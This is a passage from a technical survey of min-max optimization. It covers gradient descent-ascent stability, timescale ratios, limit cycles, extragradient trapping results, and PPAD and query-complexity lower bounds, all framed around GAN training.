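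The fourth assumption is the most demanding because it requires that each network would converge if the other were well behaved. Heusel and colleagues suggest ensuring this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The attracting points are only local, so the result also depends on where training starts.

The theorem doesn't require a zero-sum game, so it can cover the non-saturating GAN loss. The paper also extends the theorem to Adam, an optimizer that averages past gradients and rescales them. The extension assumes that the averaging windows lengthen as the steps shrink and that the average squared gradient stays stable.

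In practice, people often keep the ratio constant. Then y always lags somewhat behind its best response, and the theorem no longer applies. Heusel and colleagues note that when the timescales are equal, one can prove only that the players keep returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution. They also warn that learning rates don't translate directly into speeds, because the two networks disturb each other by different amounts.

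### The threshold for a constant ratio

A small example shows how large a constant ratio has to be. Take

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4.

The origin isn't a saddle point. If y is fixed at 0, the function is −x²/2, which is largest at x = 0, so the minimizing player would do better by moving x in either direction. But the origin is the best choice once y's response is taken into account. The best response to x is y = 4x, and substituting that gives g(x) = 3.5x², which is smallest at zero.

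With the timescale ratio τ, the flow is

dx/dt = x − 2y,  dy/dt = τ(2x − y/2),

and its Jacobian is

[ 1    −2 ]
[ 2τ  −τ/2 ].

The trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) is 1 − τ/2, and the determinant (their product) is −τ/2 + 4τ = 3.5τ. A two-by-two system is stable when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, so the origin attracts nearby trajectories if τ is above 2 and repels them if τ is below 2. At exactly 2, the trajectories are closed orbits.

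The table shows how simultaneous GDA behaves on this function. The last column gives the long-run number of steps needed to halve the distance to the origin.

| Timescale ratio τ | Largest step size for x | Steps to halve the distance at the best step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no step works | never |
| 2 | no step works | never |
| 4 | 0.071 | about 77 |
| 10 | 0.114 | about 11 |
| 60 | 0.133 | less than 1 |
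| 1,000 | 0.0041 | about 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | about 250 |

Convergence is slow just above the threshold because the rotation is still strong. It is also slow far above the threshold, because the curvature in y limits y's step size to about 4 and therefore x's step size to about 4/τ.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, introduced a name for points like this origin. A point (a, b) is a local minmax point if b is a local maximum of f(a, y), and a is a local minimum of the function

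max of f(x, y) over all y within ε of b

for every sufficiently small ε. They argue that this suits GANs and adversarial training better than a saddle point does, because the order of play matters in both. A developer first chooses a classifier, for example, and an attacker then looks for inputs that fool it.

Every local saddle point is also a local minmax point, but some functions have local minmax points and no local saddle points. For example, sin(x + y) has no local saddle points because its curvature in x equals its curvature in y at every stationary point. But every point where x + y = π/2 is a local minmax point, because a small change in y can offset any small change in x and restore the maximum.

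With one variable per player, a stationary point is a strict local minmax point if

f_yy < 0  and  f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0.

The second expression is the curvature of g, which is −1 + 8 = 7 in the example. Jin and colleagues proved that, as τ tends to infinity, the stable points of the flow are exactly the strict local minmax points, except possibly for points where f has zero curvature in some y direction. They also showed that no fixed ratio works for all functions. In the one-variable case, the threshold is −f_xx/|f_yy|, which can be arbitrarily large if f curves weakly in y.

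For any one strict local minmax point, though, a finite ratio is enough. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved this for any number of variables in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. If the second derivatives satisfy a mild non-degeneracy condition, a stationary point is stable for all τ above some finite τ* if and only if it is a strict local minmax point.

Their proof also gives a way to compute τ*. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian move continuously as τ changes, so stability can change only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and a pair on that axis sums to zero. Fiez and Ratliff therefore build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of pairs of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, and find the values of τ at which its determinant is zero. The largest positive value is τ*. If no positive value exists,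 a strict local minmax point is stable at every ratio, as strict local saddle points always are. In the worked example, the relevant sum is the trace, 1 − τ/2, which is zero at τ = 2.

A large ratio can also make points that aren't solutions unstable. On the earlier function 1.5x² + 2xy + 0.5y², equal-speed GDA converges to the origin, even though y is at the minimum of its own payoff there. With ratio τ, the Jacobian of the flow has trace τ − 3 and determinant τ, so the origin becomes unstable when τ exceeds 3. Fiez and Ratliff proved, again under a non-degeneracy condition, that every stable point of the equal-speed flow that isn't a strict local minmax point becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

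The worked example also corrects a detail in the GAN theorem. Heusel and colleagues call the limit a local Nash equilibrium, which in a min-max problem is a local saddle point. In the example, y converges to 4x when x is fixed, and x then converges to 0, as their fourth assumption requires. But the player controlling x could still gain by moving away from the origin while y stays fixed, so the limit here is a local minmax point and not a local saddle point.

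These stability results are all local. They describe what happens near a stationary point but don't guarantee that the players ever get close to one.

### Guarantees from any starting point

Global guarantees need more structure. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) assumes that f is smooth and concave in y, but not necessarily convex in x, and that y stays in a bounded convex set. Finding the global minimum of g is then NP-hard in general, so the goal is to find a point where g is nearly stationary.

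If f is strongly concave in y, each ascent step closes a fixed fraction of the gap between y and its best response, and each step in x widens it in proportion to the step's size. When x moves slowly enough, the gap stays small and x roughly follows the gradient of g. The number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a gradient norm of ε grows like κ²/ε² with exact gradients and κ³/ε⁴ with noisy ones. Here κ = L/μ as before, except that μ is the smallest curvature in y alone.

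If f is only concave in y, g can have kinks. For example, if f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1, then g(x) = |x|, whose slope has size 1 everywhere except at the solution. Lin and colleagues therefore measure progress with the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of g. When the envelope's gradient is small, x is close to a point where g is nearly stationary. The number of gradient evaluations rises to the order of 1/ε⁶ with exact gradients and 1/ε⁸ with noisy ones, so halving the error takes 64 or 256 times as many.

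The theorem concerns only x, and the algorithm returns x from a randomly chosen step, so the result doesn't rule out cycling. In the bounded version of xy, the flow conserves τx² + y² until y reaches a limit. Since y can't go beyond 1, the players end up on the loop τx² + y² = 1. They cycle forever, with y swinging between −1 and 1, but x stays within 1/√τ of the solution, which is 0.01 when τ = 10,000. This may be good enough for someone who wants a robust classifier and doesn't care about the attacks used to train it, but it isn't convergence to a saddle point.

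Convergence of both players is possible under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the gradient to be large whenever a player is far from its optimal payoff. The two-sided version has constants μ₁ and μ₂ such that, at every point,

‖∂f/∂x‖² ≥ 2μ₁ [f(x, y) − min over x' of f(x', y)],
‖∂f/∂y‖² ≥ 2μ₂ [max over y' of f(x, y') − f(x, y)].

Strong convexity-concavity implies this condition, but the converse is false. For example, the function

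x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y

satisfies it without being convex-concave. Because a player's gradient can be zero only at a best response, every stationary point is a saddle point. GDA can't converge to a wrong point, as it can in the earlier examples.

Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, proved that alternating GDA converges exponentially to a saddle point from every starting point, provided that one exists and y learns sufficiently faster than x. Their proof tracks

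[g(x) − min g] + 0.1 [g(x) − f(x, y)].

The first bracket measures how far x is from the minimum of g, and the second measures how far y is from its best response. With step sizes 1/L for y and μ₂²/(18L³) for x, this quantity shrinks by a fraction of at least μ₁μ₂²/(36L³) per step.

If μ₁ and μ₂ are both L/10, the timescale ratio is 1,800, and the bound guarantees only that the error halves about every 25,000 steps. With noisy gradients, constant step sizes reach only a neighbourhood of the solution. If the step sizes decrease suitably, the expected error goes to zero like 1/t.

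Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, proved that the corresponding continuous-time flow converges exponentially when the two players move at different speeds. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) used the two-sided PL condition and alternating GDA to study games between neural networks.

### A cycle under two-sided PL conditions

These proofs left open whether the players need different speeds or whether the separation only makes the proof easier. Yang and colleagues observed that GDA with equal learning rates sometimes failed to reach a saddle point, even when the rates were small. This is some evidence that the two-sided PL condition is not enough for GDA to converge at equal rates, although the ordinary PL condition is enough for gradient descent on a single function.

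Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, settled the question for the continuous-time flow with a counterexample. He constructed an infinitely differentiable function on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the two-sided PL condition and whose only stationary point is a saddle at the origin. For every starting point in some open set, the equal-speed flow follows a closed orbit around the saddle. Because the set is open, a small enough change to the starting point doesn't make the flow converge.

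The construction starts from a useful fact about PL functions. With one variable per player on a bounded square, f satisfies the two-sided PL condition if

f_xx > 0 wherever ∂f/∂x = 0,  and  f_yy < 0 wherever ∂f/∂y = 0.

The condition therefore fixes the sign of f's curvature in each player's variables only where that player's gradient is zero. Elsewhere, the curvature can have the opposite sign, so the condition does not rule out a cycle.

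Mourrat builds the level lines of f before choosing its values. Suppose that we want the flow to conserve some quantity E(x, y), whose level curves are closed loops. Along the flow, E changes at the rate

−(∂E/∂x)(∂f/∂x) + (∂E/∂y)(∂f/∂y).

This is zero if the level lines of f run in the direction (−∂E/∂x, ∂E/∂y), because the gradient of f is perpendicular to its level lines. With E = x² + y², the level lines are the hyperbolas on which xy is constant, which gives the familiar game f = xy. That game violates the PL condition because f_xx is zero everywhere.

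Mourrat instead uses

E = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴

in the outer part of the domain. Its level curves look like rounded squares rotated by 22.5 degrees. This change tilts the lines where the gradients are zero. Specifically, ∂f/∂x is zero on the line y = −γx and ∂f/∂y is zero on x = γy, where γ is about 0.253. The tilt makes it possible to have the right curvature on both lines.

Near the origin, the function is simply

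(γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y²,

on which the flow spirals inwards. A smooth transition connects this region to the outer one. Apart from the level lines that run into the origin, each level line crosses the two tilted lines exactly once in total. Mourrat gives the whole level line the value that the quadratic function above has at the crossing. He then checks that the resulting f is smooth and has the required curvature on both tilted lines.

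Making f strongly convex in x doesn't remove the cycle. If we replace f by

F = e^(βf)/β

with a large constant β, the level lines stay the same, but F becomes strongly convex in x and still satisfies the PL condition in y. Both players' gradients are multiplied by the same positive factor, e^(βf), so the flow follows the same loops at a different speed.

The result is for equal speeds (τ = 1), so it doesn't contradict the convergence theorems for separate speeds. It also doesn't rule out local convergence. Mourrat proved that, under the two-sided PL condition, the equal-speed flow converges if it starts close enough to the saddle point and f isn't constant along either axis through that point. Under these conditions, f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0 at the saddle point, so the earlier calculation for contraction and rotation applies.

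The theorem doesn't cover discrete GDA. Mourrat expects the same failure there, but his closed orbits form a continuous family, so even a small discretization error could push the players from one orbit to another. He suggests first modifying the function so that it has an attracting limit cycle, which would be more robust to such errors.

### Oscillation in games over distributions

Another way to try to stop cycling is to let each player choose a probability distribution over its variable and reward it for spreading the probability out. If x has distribution p and y has distribution q, the objective is the average of f plus

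ε H(p) − ε H(q),

where H is the negative of the entropy and ε > 0 sets the strength of the reward. One can picture each distribution as a large population of particles. Each particle follows its own gradient against the average opponent, with some random noise whose strength depends on ε. Researchers call this the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow.

There were reasons to expect convergence. The regularized game has a unique equilibrium, and under mild assumptions the entropy term gives each player's problem a counterpart of the PL condition. Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* that the flow converges exponentially if it starts near the equilibrium.

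But the equal-speed flow need not converge from farther away, as Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) showed in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*. Their example is

f(x, y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12,

where α sets the strength of the interaction. Without noise, and with each population concentrated at a single point (m, n), the flow is

dm/dt = −αn + m − m³/3,  dn/dt = αm + n − n³/3.

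The squared distance from the origin, r² = m² + n², changes at the rate

2r² − (2/3)(m⁴ + n⁴).

The first term dominates near the origin and moves the players outwards, while the second dominates far away and moves them inwards. An attracting limit cycle lies in between, and it approaches a circle of radius 2 as α grows.

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that this cycle persists under a little noise. If α is large enough and ε is small enough, populations that start concentrated near the cycle stay close to it forever. Their averages keep circling the origin, so they never converge to the equilibrium, where both averages are zero. The proof uses the cycle's attraction to show that random fluctuations don't build up from one lap to the next.

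The theorem covers strong interaction and weak regularization, so it doesn't rule out convergence when ε is larger. Seo and colleagues adapted the example to variables that wrap around, like angles, so it doesn't depend on x and y being unbounded. Modified flows in which one population evolves much faster than the other do converge globally, as with PL conditions.

### The cost of separating the speeds

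Choosing a ratio requires information that is hard to get. The threshold from Fiez and Ratliff depends on the second derivatives at the solution, which is unknown before training. The global theorems use bounds on the smoothness and curvature of f, which are usually unknown for a neural network. Setting the ratio very high to be safe slows training, because stability limits the size of y's steps and x must take much smaller ones.

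Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, studied functions that are L-smooth and satisfy a PL condition with constant μ in y, but may be nonconvex in x. Ha proved that a guarantee covering all such functions requires a ratio of at least order κ², where κ = L/μ. If the ratio is of smaller order, GDA can fail to find a stationary point of g even with exact gradients. For κ = 100, the required ratio is of order 10,000.

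This is much larger than the ratio needed for local convergence. When f is strongly concave in y, the threshold −f_xx/|f_yy| from the one-variable stability calculation is at most κ. Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under the same assumption, a ratio of order κ is enough for local convergence in general, and that smaller orders can fail.

Ratios above κ² don't help either. One of Ha's hard examples contains a long corridor where g has a constant gentle slope. A larger ratio makes x's steps smaller, so x takes longer to get through. In another part of the example, noise in y's gradient leaves an error in y, which pushes x in the wrong direction. Larger steps would move x through the corridor faster but would also let more of this noise reach it.

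Together, these examples show that stochastic GDA needs a number of steps of order

κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴

to reach an average gradient norm of ε for g, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and the formula leaves out factors that depend on L and the starting point. Existing convergence proofs match this bound, so tuning can improve only the constant. The result applies to both simultaneous and alternating updates, provided that the ratio is fixed and the step sizes never increase.

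A modified method does better. Smoothed alternating GDA adds a pull that keeps x close to a slowly moving average of its past values. Its cost is of order

κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors. For κ = 100, this reduces the term without noise by a factor of about 100 and the noise term by a factor of about 10,000, if the constants are similar.

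## Counterexamples and lower bounds outside the convex-concave case

The convergence proofs so far all assume some structure, such as convexity-concavity or a PL condition. Without such structure, the players can settle into an attracting limit cycle, and even the methods that converge on f(x, y) = xy can end up on the same cycle. More broadly, complexity theory shows that no algorithm that queries f and its gradient can efficiently find even an approximate stationary point of every smooth function.

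### An attracting limit cycle

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, add a small term to the game xy:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

With ε small and positive, the flow is

dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³).

Half the squared distance from the origin changes at rate ε(y² − y⁴), because the interaction terms cancel as before. The new term therefore pushes the players outwards when |y| is below 1 and inwards when it is above 1.

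Over a single lap, the players almost follow a circle of some radius r, so y is close to r sin t. The average of y² over the lap is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. Half the squared distance therefore changes at an average rate of

ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8),

which is zero at r² = 4/3, or r ≈ 1.15. The rate is positive inside this circle and negative outside it, so the players approach a loop near it from both sides. With ε = 0.01, their distance from the loop shrinks by about 6% per lap.

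The only stationary point is the origin, where the maximizing player is at a local minimum of its own payoff. This game has no saddle point, so one could object that the players had nothing to find. But a similar cycle can surround a genuine solution. Take

f(x, y) = xy − ε(y²/2 − y⁴/2 + 2y⁶/15).

The bracket is positive for every y except 0, so the origin is a saddle point. It is also the only stationary point. The same averaging gives the rate

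−(εr²/4)(1 − r²)(2 − r²).

Trajectories that start within a distance of about 1 from the saddle point spiral into it. Those that start farther out approach an attracting loop of radius about 1.41. A repelling loop of radius about 1 separates the two groups.

Hsieh and colleagues give an example with the same layout, in which a repelling loop shields a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.4). It is

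f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y),  with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

They call the shielded point a desirable solution that the algorithms miss. However, it is another stable but wrong point, because the second derivative of f in y is about +0.37 there, which puts the maximizing player at a local minimum of its own payoff.

### Why extragradient can be trapped too

Hsieh and colleagues proved that such cycles also trap the improved methods. They write each method as

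z⁺ = z + h(v(z) + error),

where v is the velocity of the flow and the step size h shrinks during the run. For GDA, the error is just the gradient noise. Extragradient has an additional error, the difference between the velocities at the trial point and at the current point, which is at most proportional to h. As h goes to zero, this difference disappears, and both methods follow the same flow in the long run.

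The argument also covers optimistic GDA, the proximal point method, negative momentum, alternating updates and schemes in which one player takes several steps per turn. The noise must have mean zero and bounded variance, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n. Suppose the flow has an attractor and the players start close enough to it. If the steps are small enough, the players then converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as we like, whether the attractor is a solution or a cycle.

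The game xy is misleading because its flow keeps the players at a constant distance from the origin, so differences between methods of order h² per step determine the outcome. The added term in the first example changes the squared distance by a fraction of order hε per step, which is larger than h² once h is well below ε.

The same comparison shows that a larger step can prevent cycling when the gradients are exact and the step size stays constant. Near the origin, the added term increases the squared distance by a fraction of up to about hε per step, while extragradient reduces it by a fraction of about h². If h is larger than ε, the players converge to the origin and there is no cycle, although the origin is a bad outcome for y. In the example with a saddle point, a constant step above about ε/8 removes both loops, and extragradient reaches the saddle point unless the players start very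 far out. Small steps therefore contribute to the cycling, but shrinking the steps is also the standard way to average out gradient noise.

Hsieh and colleagues also tried adaptive methods, such as Adam, and several methods that use second derivatives. None of them solved the two examples, and some adaptive methods tended towards points where the roles of minimum and maximum are reversed.

### Where GDA and optimistic GDA can settle

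When the players do converge, the limit need not be a solution. Daskalakis and Panageas, in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, characterized the possible limits for small constant steps. They proved that the starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable stationary point have total volume zero. The same holds for optimistic GDA if the matrix of second derivatives is always invertible. The stable points are nested:

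local saddle points ⊂ stable points of GDA ⊂ stable points of optimistic GDA.

The first inclusion excludes borderline cases such as the origin of xy, where the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have real part zero. Both inclusions are strict. For example, the origin is stable under GDA for

f(x, y) = −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2,

since the eigenvalues are −0.2 and −0.55. It is a local minmax point but not a saddle point.

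Optimistic GDA adds the borderline points at which GDA would spiral slowly outwards. This is how it solves xy, but its damping doesn't distinguish solutions from other stationary points. For

f(x, y) = x²/4 + xy + y²/4,

the eigenvalues are about ±0.87i. GDA spirals away from the origin, while optimistic GDA converges to it, even though y is at the minimum of its own payoff.

### Bilinear games hidden behind networks

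Cycles like these may need specially chosen polynomials. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied a class of games that resembles GANs more closely, which they call hidden bilinear games. Each player chooses weights, a smooth function such as a network turns those weights into a strategy, and the strategies are played in an ordinary bilinear game. Because of these functions, the objective is generally neither convex in x nor concave in y.

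With two actions per player, let P(x) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the weights x and y produce, and let p and q be their equilibrium values. Apart from scale and terms that don't affect the argument, the objective is (P(x) − p)(Q(y) − q), and the flow is

dx/dt = −(Q(y) − q)∇P(x),  dy/dt = (P(x) − p)∇Q(y).

The weights x can only move back and forth along the path that gradient ascent on P would follow. The value of P identifies the position on this path, however many weights there are. The same is true of y and Q, so the system reduces to two variables.

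Flokas and colleagues found a conserved quantity for this reduced system. If the hidden game is matching pennies and each probability is a logistic function of one weight, the quantity

1/(P(1 − P)) + 1/(Q(1 − Q))

stays constant. It is smallest at the equilibrium, where P = Q = ½, and its other level curves are closed loops around that point. The players therefore cycle forever unless they start at the equilibrium. With more actions, a separate logistic function for each probability makes the flow recurrent, as in ordinary zero-sum games. Simultaneous GDA with discrete steps does no better, because the conserved quantity of the flow then never decreases.

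In the two-action case, the time averages of P and Q converge to p and q. Averaging these outputs avoids the earlier problem with averaging network weights, but it requires keeping many versions of each network.

The cycling result requires that each network can reach its equilibrium probability from where it starts. Otherwise, the players can get stuck. Suppose that p is 0.5 but P has a local maximum of 0.3. While Q is below q, the minimizing player raises P until it stops at this local maximum. Since P is still below p, the maximizing player keeps lowering Q until Q reaches a local minimum. Both gradients are now zero, but the strategies are not an equilibrium of the hidden game. Flokas and colleagues proved that this kind of convergence can occur from a set of starting points with positive volume, in both continuous and discrete time.

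### How hard it is to find a stationary point

These counterexamples concern particular methods, so a cleverer algorithm might avoid them. Complexity theory asks how well any algorithm can do.

When gradient descent minimizes an L-smooth nonconvex function f, each step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). Since f can't fall below its minimum, the gradient norm can exceed ε for only about 1/ε² steps, regardless of the number of variables. This argument fails for min-max problems because f need not decrease steadily.

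The goal in these results is to find an approximate stationary point, where neither player has a feasible direction that improves its payoff by more than ε to first order. Every local saddle point and local minmax point satisfies this condition exactly, so a lower bound for finding approximate stationary points also applies to finding either of these. In the black-box model, the algorithm can only query the values and gradients of f at chosen points, and complexity is the number of queries. In the white-box model, the algorithm is given the circuit or formula that computes f, and complexity is computing time.

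The white-box results use the class PPAD, which contains the search problems that reduce to this one: given one end of a path in an exponentially large graph of separate paths and cycles, find another end. Another end always exists, but nobody knows an efficient general way to find one. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-hard.

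Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved the first hardness result in 2021, for problems with coupled constraints, where one player's choice restricts what the other may choose. Finding an approximate stationary point is then PPAD-hard, and in the black-box model it takes a number of queries exponential in 1/ε or the dimension d. Their construction forces x and y to stay close. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) that this construction is hard even when f is concave in y, a case that efficient algorithms can solve when the constraints are separate. The difficulty therefore came from the coupling, and GANs have no coupled constraints.

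*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) removed the coupling and proved PPAD-hardness when each player can choose any point in the cube [0, 1]^d, regardless of the other's choice. Hardness proofs for games often have one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, rewarding one player for imitating rewards the other for moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode information in the distance between the players' points, x and y. Each node of a logical circuit has its own block of variables, which encodes 1 if the two players' values are far apart and 0 if they are close. Every block also contains a second PPAD-hard problem, and if the block fails to transmit the right value, the stationary point gives a solution to that problem. Any stationary point therefore solves one hard problem or the other.

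This result assumes that no efficient algorithm exists for all of PPAD. In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and two co-authors proved a query bound without that assumption. They gave the circuit extra gates whose behaviour an algorithm can learn only through queries. On the same cubes, any algorithm then needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even with unlimited computation between queries. The bound still holds if the algorithm can also query derivatives up to any fixed order.

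The functions in these proofs are complicated, but in June 2026 Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic functions on the cube in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. The problem is hard even when the quadratics have no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three products. Bilinear games x'By, which allow only products between the two players' variables, are easy to solve by linear programming, but also allowing products between a player's own variables makes the problem hard.

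All these constructions need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) studies games in which each player chooses a single number between 0 and 1. In the black-box model, every deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case. For minimization over one variable, bisection finds an approximate stationary point in only about log(1/ε) queries. In the white-box model, the problem is hard for CLS, a smaller class than PPAD that also contains the problem of finding stationary points by gradient descent to very high accuracy.

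| Result | Each player's choice | Access to f | Lower bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021 | many variables, coupled constraints | circuit | PPAD-hard | PPAD ≠ P |
| The same | the same | queries | exponential in 1/ε or d | none |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | a point in [0, 1]^d | circuit | PPAD-hard | PPAD ≠ P |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | a point in [0, 1]^d | queries | exponential in a power of d | none |
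| Bernasconi and colleagues, June 2026 | a point in [0, 1]^d, f quadratic | formula | PPAD-hard | PPAD ≠ P |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | a number in [0, 1] | circuit | CLS-hard | CLS ≠ P |
| The same | the same | queries, deterministic | order 1/√ε | none |

The three results for cubes require the error ε to shrink like a power of 1/d, so an algorithm that needs only polynomially many queries in d could still exist for a fixed error, such as 0.01. With one variable per player, an algorithm can check a fine grid of points, so the problem is hard only if we want many digits of accuracy. At ε = 10⁻⁶, for example, 1/√ε is only 1,000.

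### A topological barrier

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) shows an obstacle that doesn't depend on computing power. It concerns continuous update rules that leave the players in place at every stationary point. If the set of stationary points contains a loop around a hole, no such rule can bring all starting points in a box uniformly close to the set.

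The reason is that any loop in a solid box can be shrunk continuously to a point. Suppose N steps of the update rule move the whole box into a thin neighbourhood of the stationary set. Applying those N steps to every stage of the shrinking motion gives a new shrinking motion that stays inside the neighbourhood. The new motion starts from the same loop, because the loop's points are stationary. But a thin tube around a loop has a hole, so the loop can't shrink to a point inside it.

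Their main example is quadratic. With x and y in [0, 1]³ and the signs arranged so that x minimizes, it is

f(x, y) = −φ(x) − ½‖x − y‖²,  with φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂.

The maximizing player does best by setting y = x, and the minimizing player then benefits from a large φ. The stationary points all have y = x and consist of the centre of the cube and a loop along six of its edges. The barrier also holds for approximate stationary points and for all sufficiently similar quadratic games.

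The theorem covers projected GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA and momentum, with fixed or changing step sizes. It doesn't cover randomized or discontinuous methods, methods that keep moving along the stationary set, or methods designed to reach one selected stationary point. It also doesn't cover methods with memory if the memory variables fill in the hole.

Finding a single stationary point may therefore be easy. In the example, φ attains its maximum over the cube, 0, everywhere on the loop, and equals −¼ at the centre, which is a saddle point. Ordinary gradient ascent on φ reaches the loop from almost every starting point, but it fails the theorem's requirement because it takes arbitrarily long to leave the centre from starting points very close to it. As Soleymani and colleagues note, the barrier applies even to this one-player problem, so it doesn't explain why min-max problems are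 harder than minimization.

### Structure that restores convergence

The lower bounds rule out an efficient method for all smooth functions, but not for useful classes of them. One such class consists of functions that satisfy a weak Minty condition. There must be a stationary point z* and a constant ρ ≥ 0 such that, at every z,

v(z)·(z − z*) ≤ ρ‖v(z)‖².

In a convex-concave game with a saddle point, this holds with ρ = 0, since the velocity never points away from the solution. A positive ρ allows the velocity to point away to a limited extent.

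We can adapt the earlier extragradient proof to this condition. The term that was never positive can now be as large as 2hρ times the squared velocity at the trial point, and smoothness limits that velocity to 1 + hL times the current one. Each step therefore still reduces the squared distance to z* if

2ρ(1 + hL) < h(1 − hL).

The step size h must now be larger than 2ρ and still stay below an upper limit. The proof allows the largest ρ, about 0.086/L, when h ≈ 0.41/L.

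This explains why a constant step removed the cycles in the two polynomial examples. They satisfy the condition with ρ = ε and ρ = ε/4, so for small ε, extragradient with a moderate constant step converges from any bounded region. But the condition guarantees only a stationary point. In the first example, z* is the origin, where y is at a minimum of its own payoff.

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan introduced the condition in 2021, along with a version of extragradient whose update is smaller than its trial step. In 2022, Pethick and colleagues extended the approach to constrained problems and larger values of ρ, using step sizes that adapt to the local curvature. The trapping theorem also doesn't cover methods that keep the trial step fixed while the updates shrink, because their difference from GDA never disappears. The main difficulty is that nobody knows in advance whether a given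 network objective satisfies the condition.

Curvature in the hidden game can help too. Suppose that the networks' outputs P and Q enter a function K(P, Q) that is strictly convex in P and strictly concave in Q. For players with one output each, the quantity that the flow conserved in the bilinear case now changes at the rate

−(P − p)∂K/∂P + (Q − q)∂K/∂Q,

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The outputs therefore move towards equilibrium even though the objective isn't convex-concave in the weights, provided that the networks can reach it from where they start. The argument doesn't carry over directly to networks with several outputs that share weights.

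Another approach changes the algorithm so that it needs less information about f. The smoothed alternating GDA in the previous section pulls x towards a moving average of its past values. Doubly smoothed GDA, from Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, does this for both players. It runs alternating GDA on

f(x, y) + (r₁/2)‖x − z‖² − (r₂/2)‖y − w‖²,

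where z and w slowly follow x and y. The pull gives each player extra curvature while it is on the move. At a point where the players have stopped, z equals x and w equals y, so the added terms don't shift the stationary points.

On a bounded domain, this method finds a point with gradient error ε in about 1/ε⁴ steps if f is convex in x or concave in y, or if one player's objective satisfies a generalization of the PL condition. The same settings work in every case, so the user doesn't need to know which player satisfies its condition. If one player satisfies the ordinary PL condition, about 1/ε² steps are enough. This last case should include functions like Mourrat's, on which the equal-speed flow can cycle.

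Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on four games that satisfy none of these conditions and on which other methods cycle, including the shielded example from Hsieh and colleagues. It converged in all four, whereas smoothing only x led to a cycle in one. However, the games had only two variables and the parameters were tuned, and the exponential query bound rules out an efficient guarantee that covers all functions of this kind.

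Escaping a cycle also doesn't mean solving the game. The function on which one-sided smoothing failed is

k(x) + 11xy − k(y),  with k(z) = (z² − 1)(z² − 9),

and the method converges to the origin, its only stationary point. Since k has a local maximum at 0, both players are at their worst local choice there.

### From worst cases to GANs

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem shows that no efficient algorithm works for every smooth function. An efficient algorithm could still work on every GAN that people actually train, so the theorem doesn't establish a more fundamental reason why GANs are hard to train, although Bernasconi and Castiglioni present it as one. The hard functions encode logical circuits, and even the quadratic ones do so through their coefficients. There is no evidence that a GAN's loss contains anything similar.

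Worst-case results can be far from what happens in practice, as ordinary deep learning shows. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is intractable in general, yet gradient descent routinely trains large networks to a very low loss. The required accuracy also differs, because the bounds for many variables apply when the error must shrink as the dimension grows, while people usually stop training a GAN when its samples look good, whether or not the weights are near a stationary point.

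The cycles are a more plausible source of trouble because they appear in simple games and persist under small changes to the objective. But Hsieh and colleagues say they are not suggesting that such cycles are the main cause of failure in GAN training, and they leave open whether the cycles occur in large experiments.

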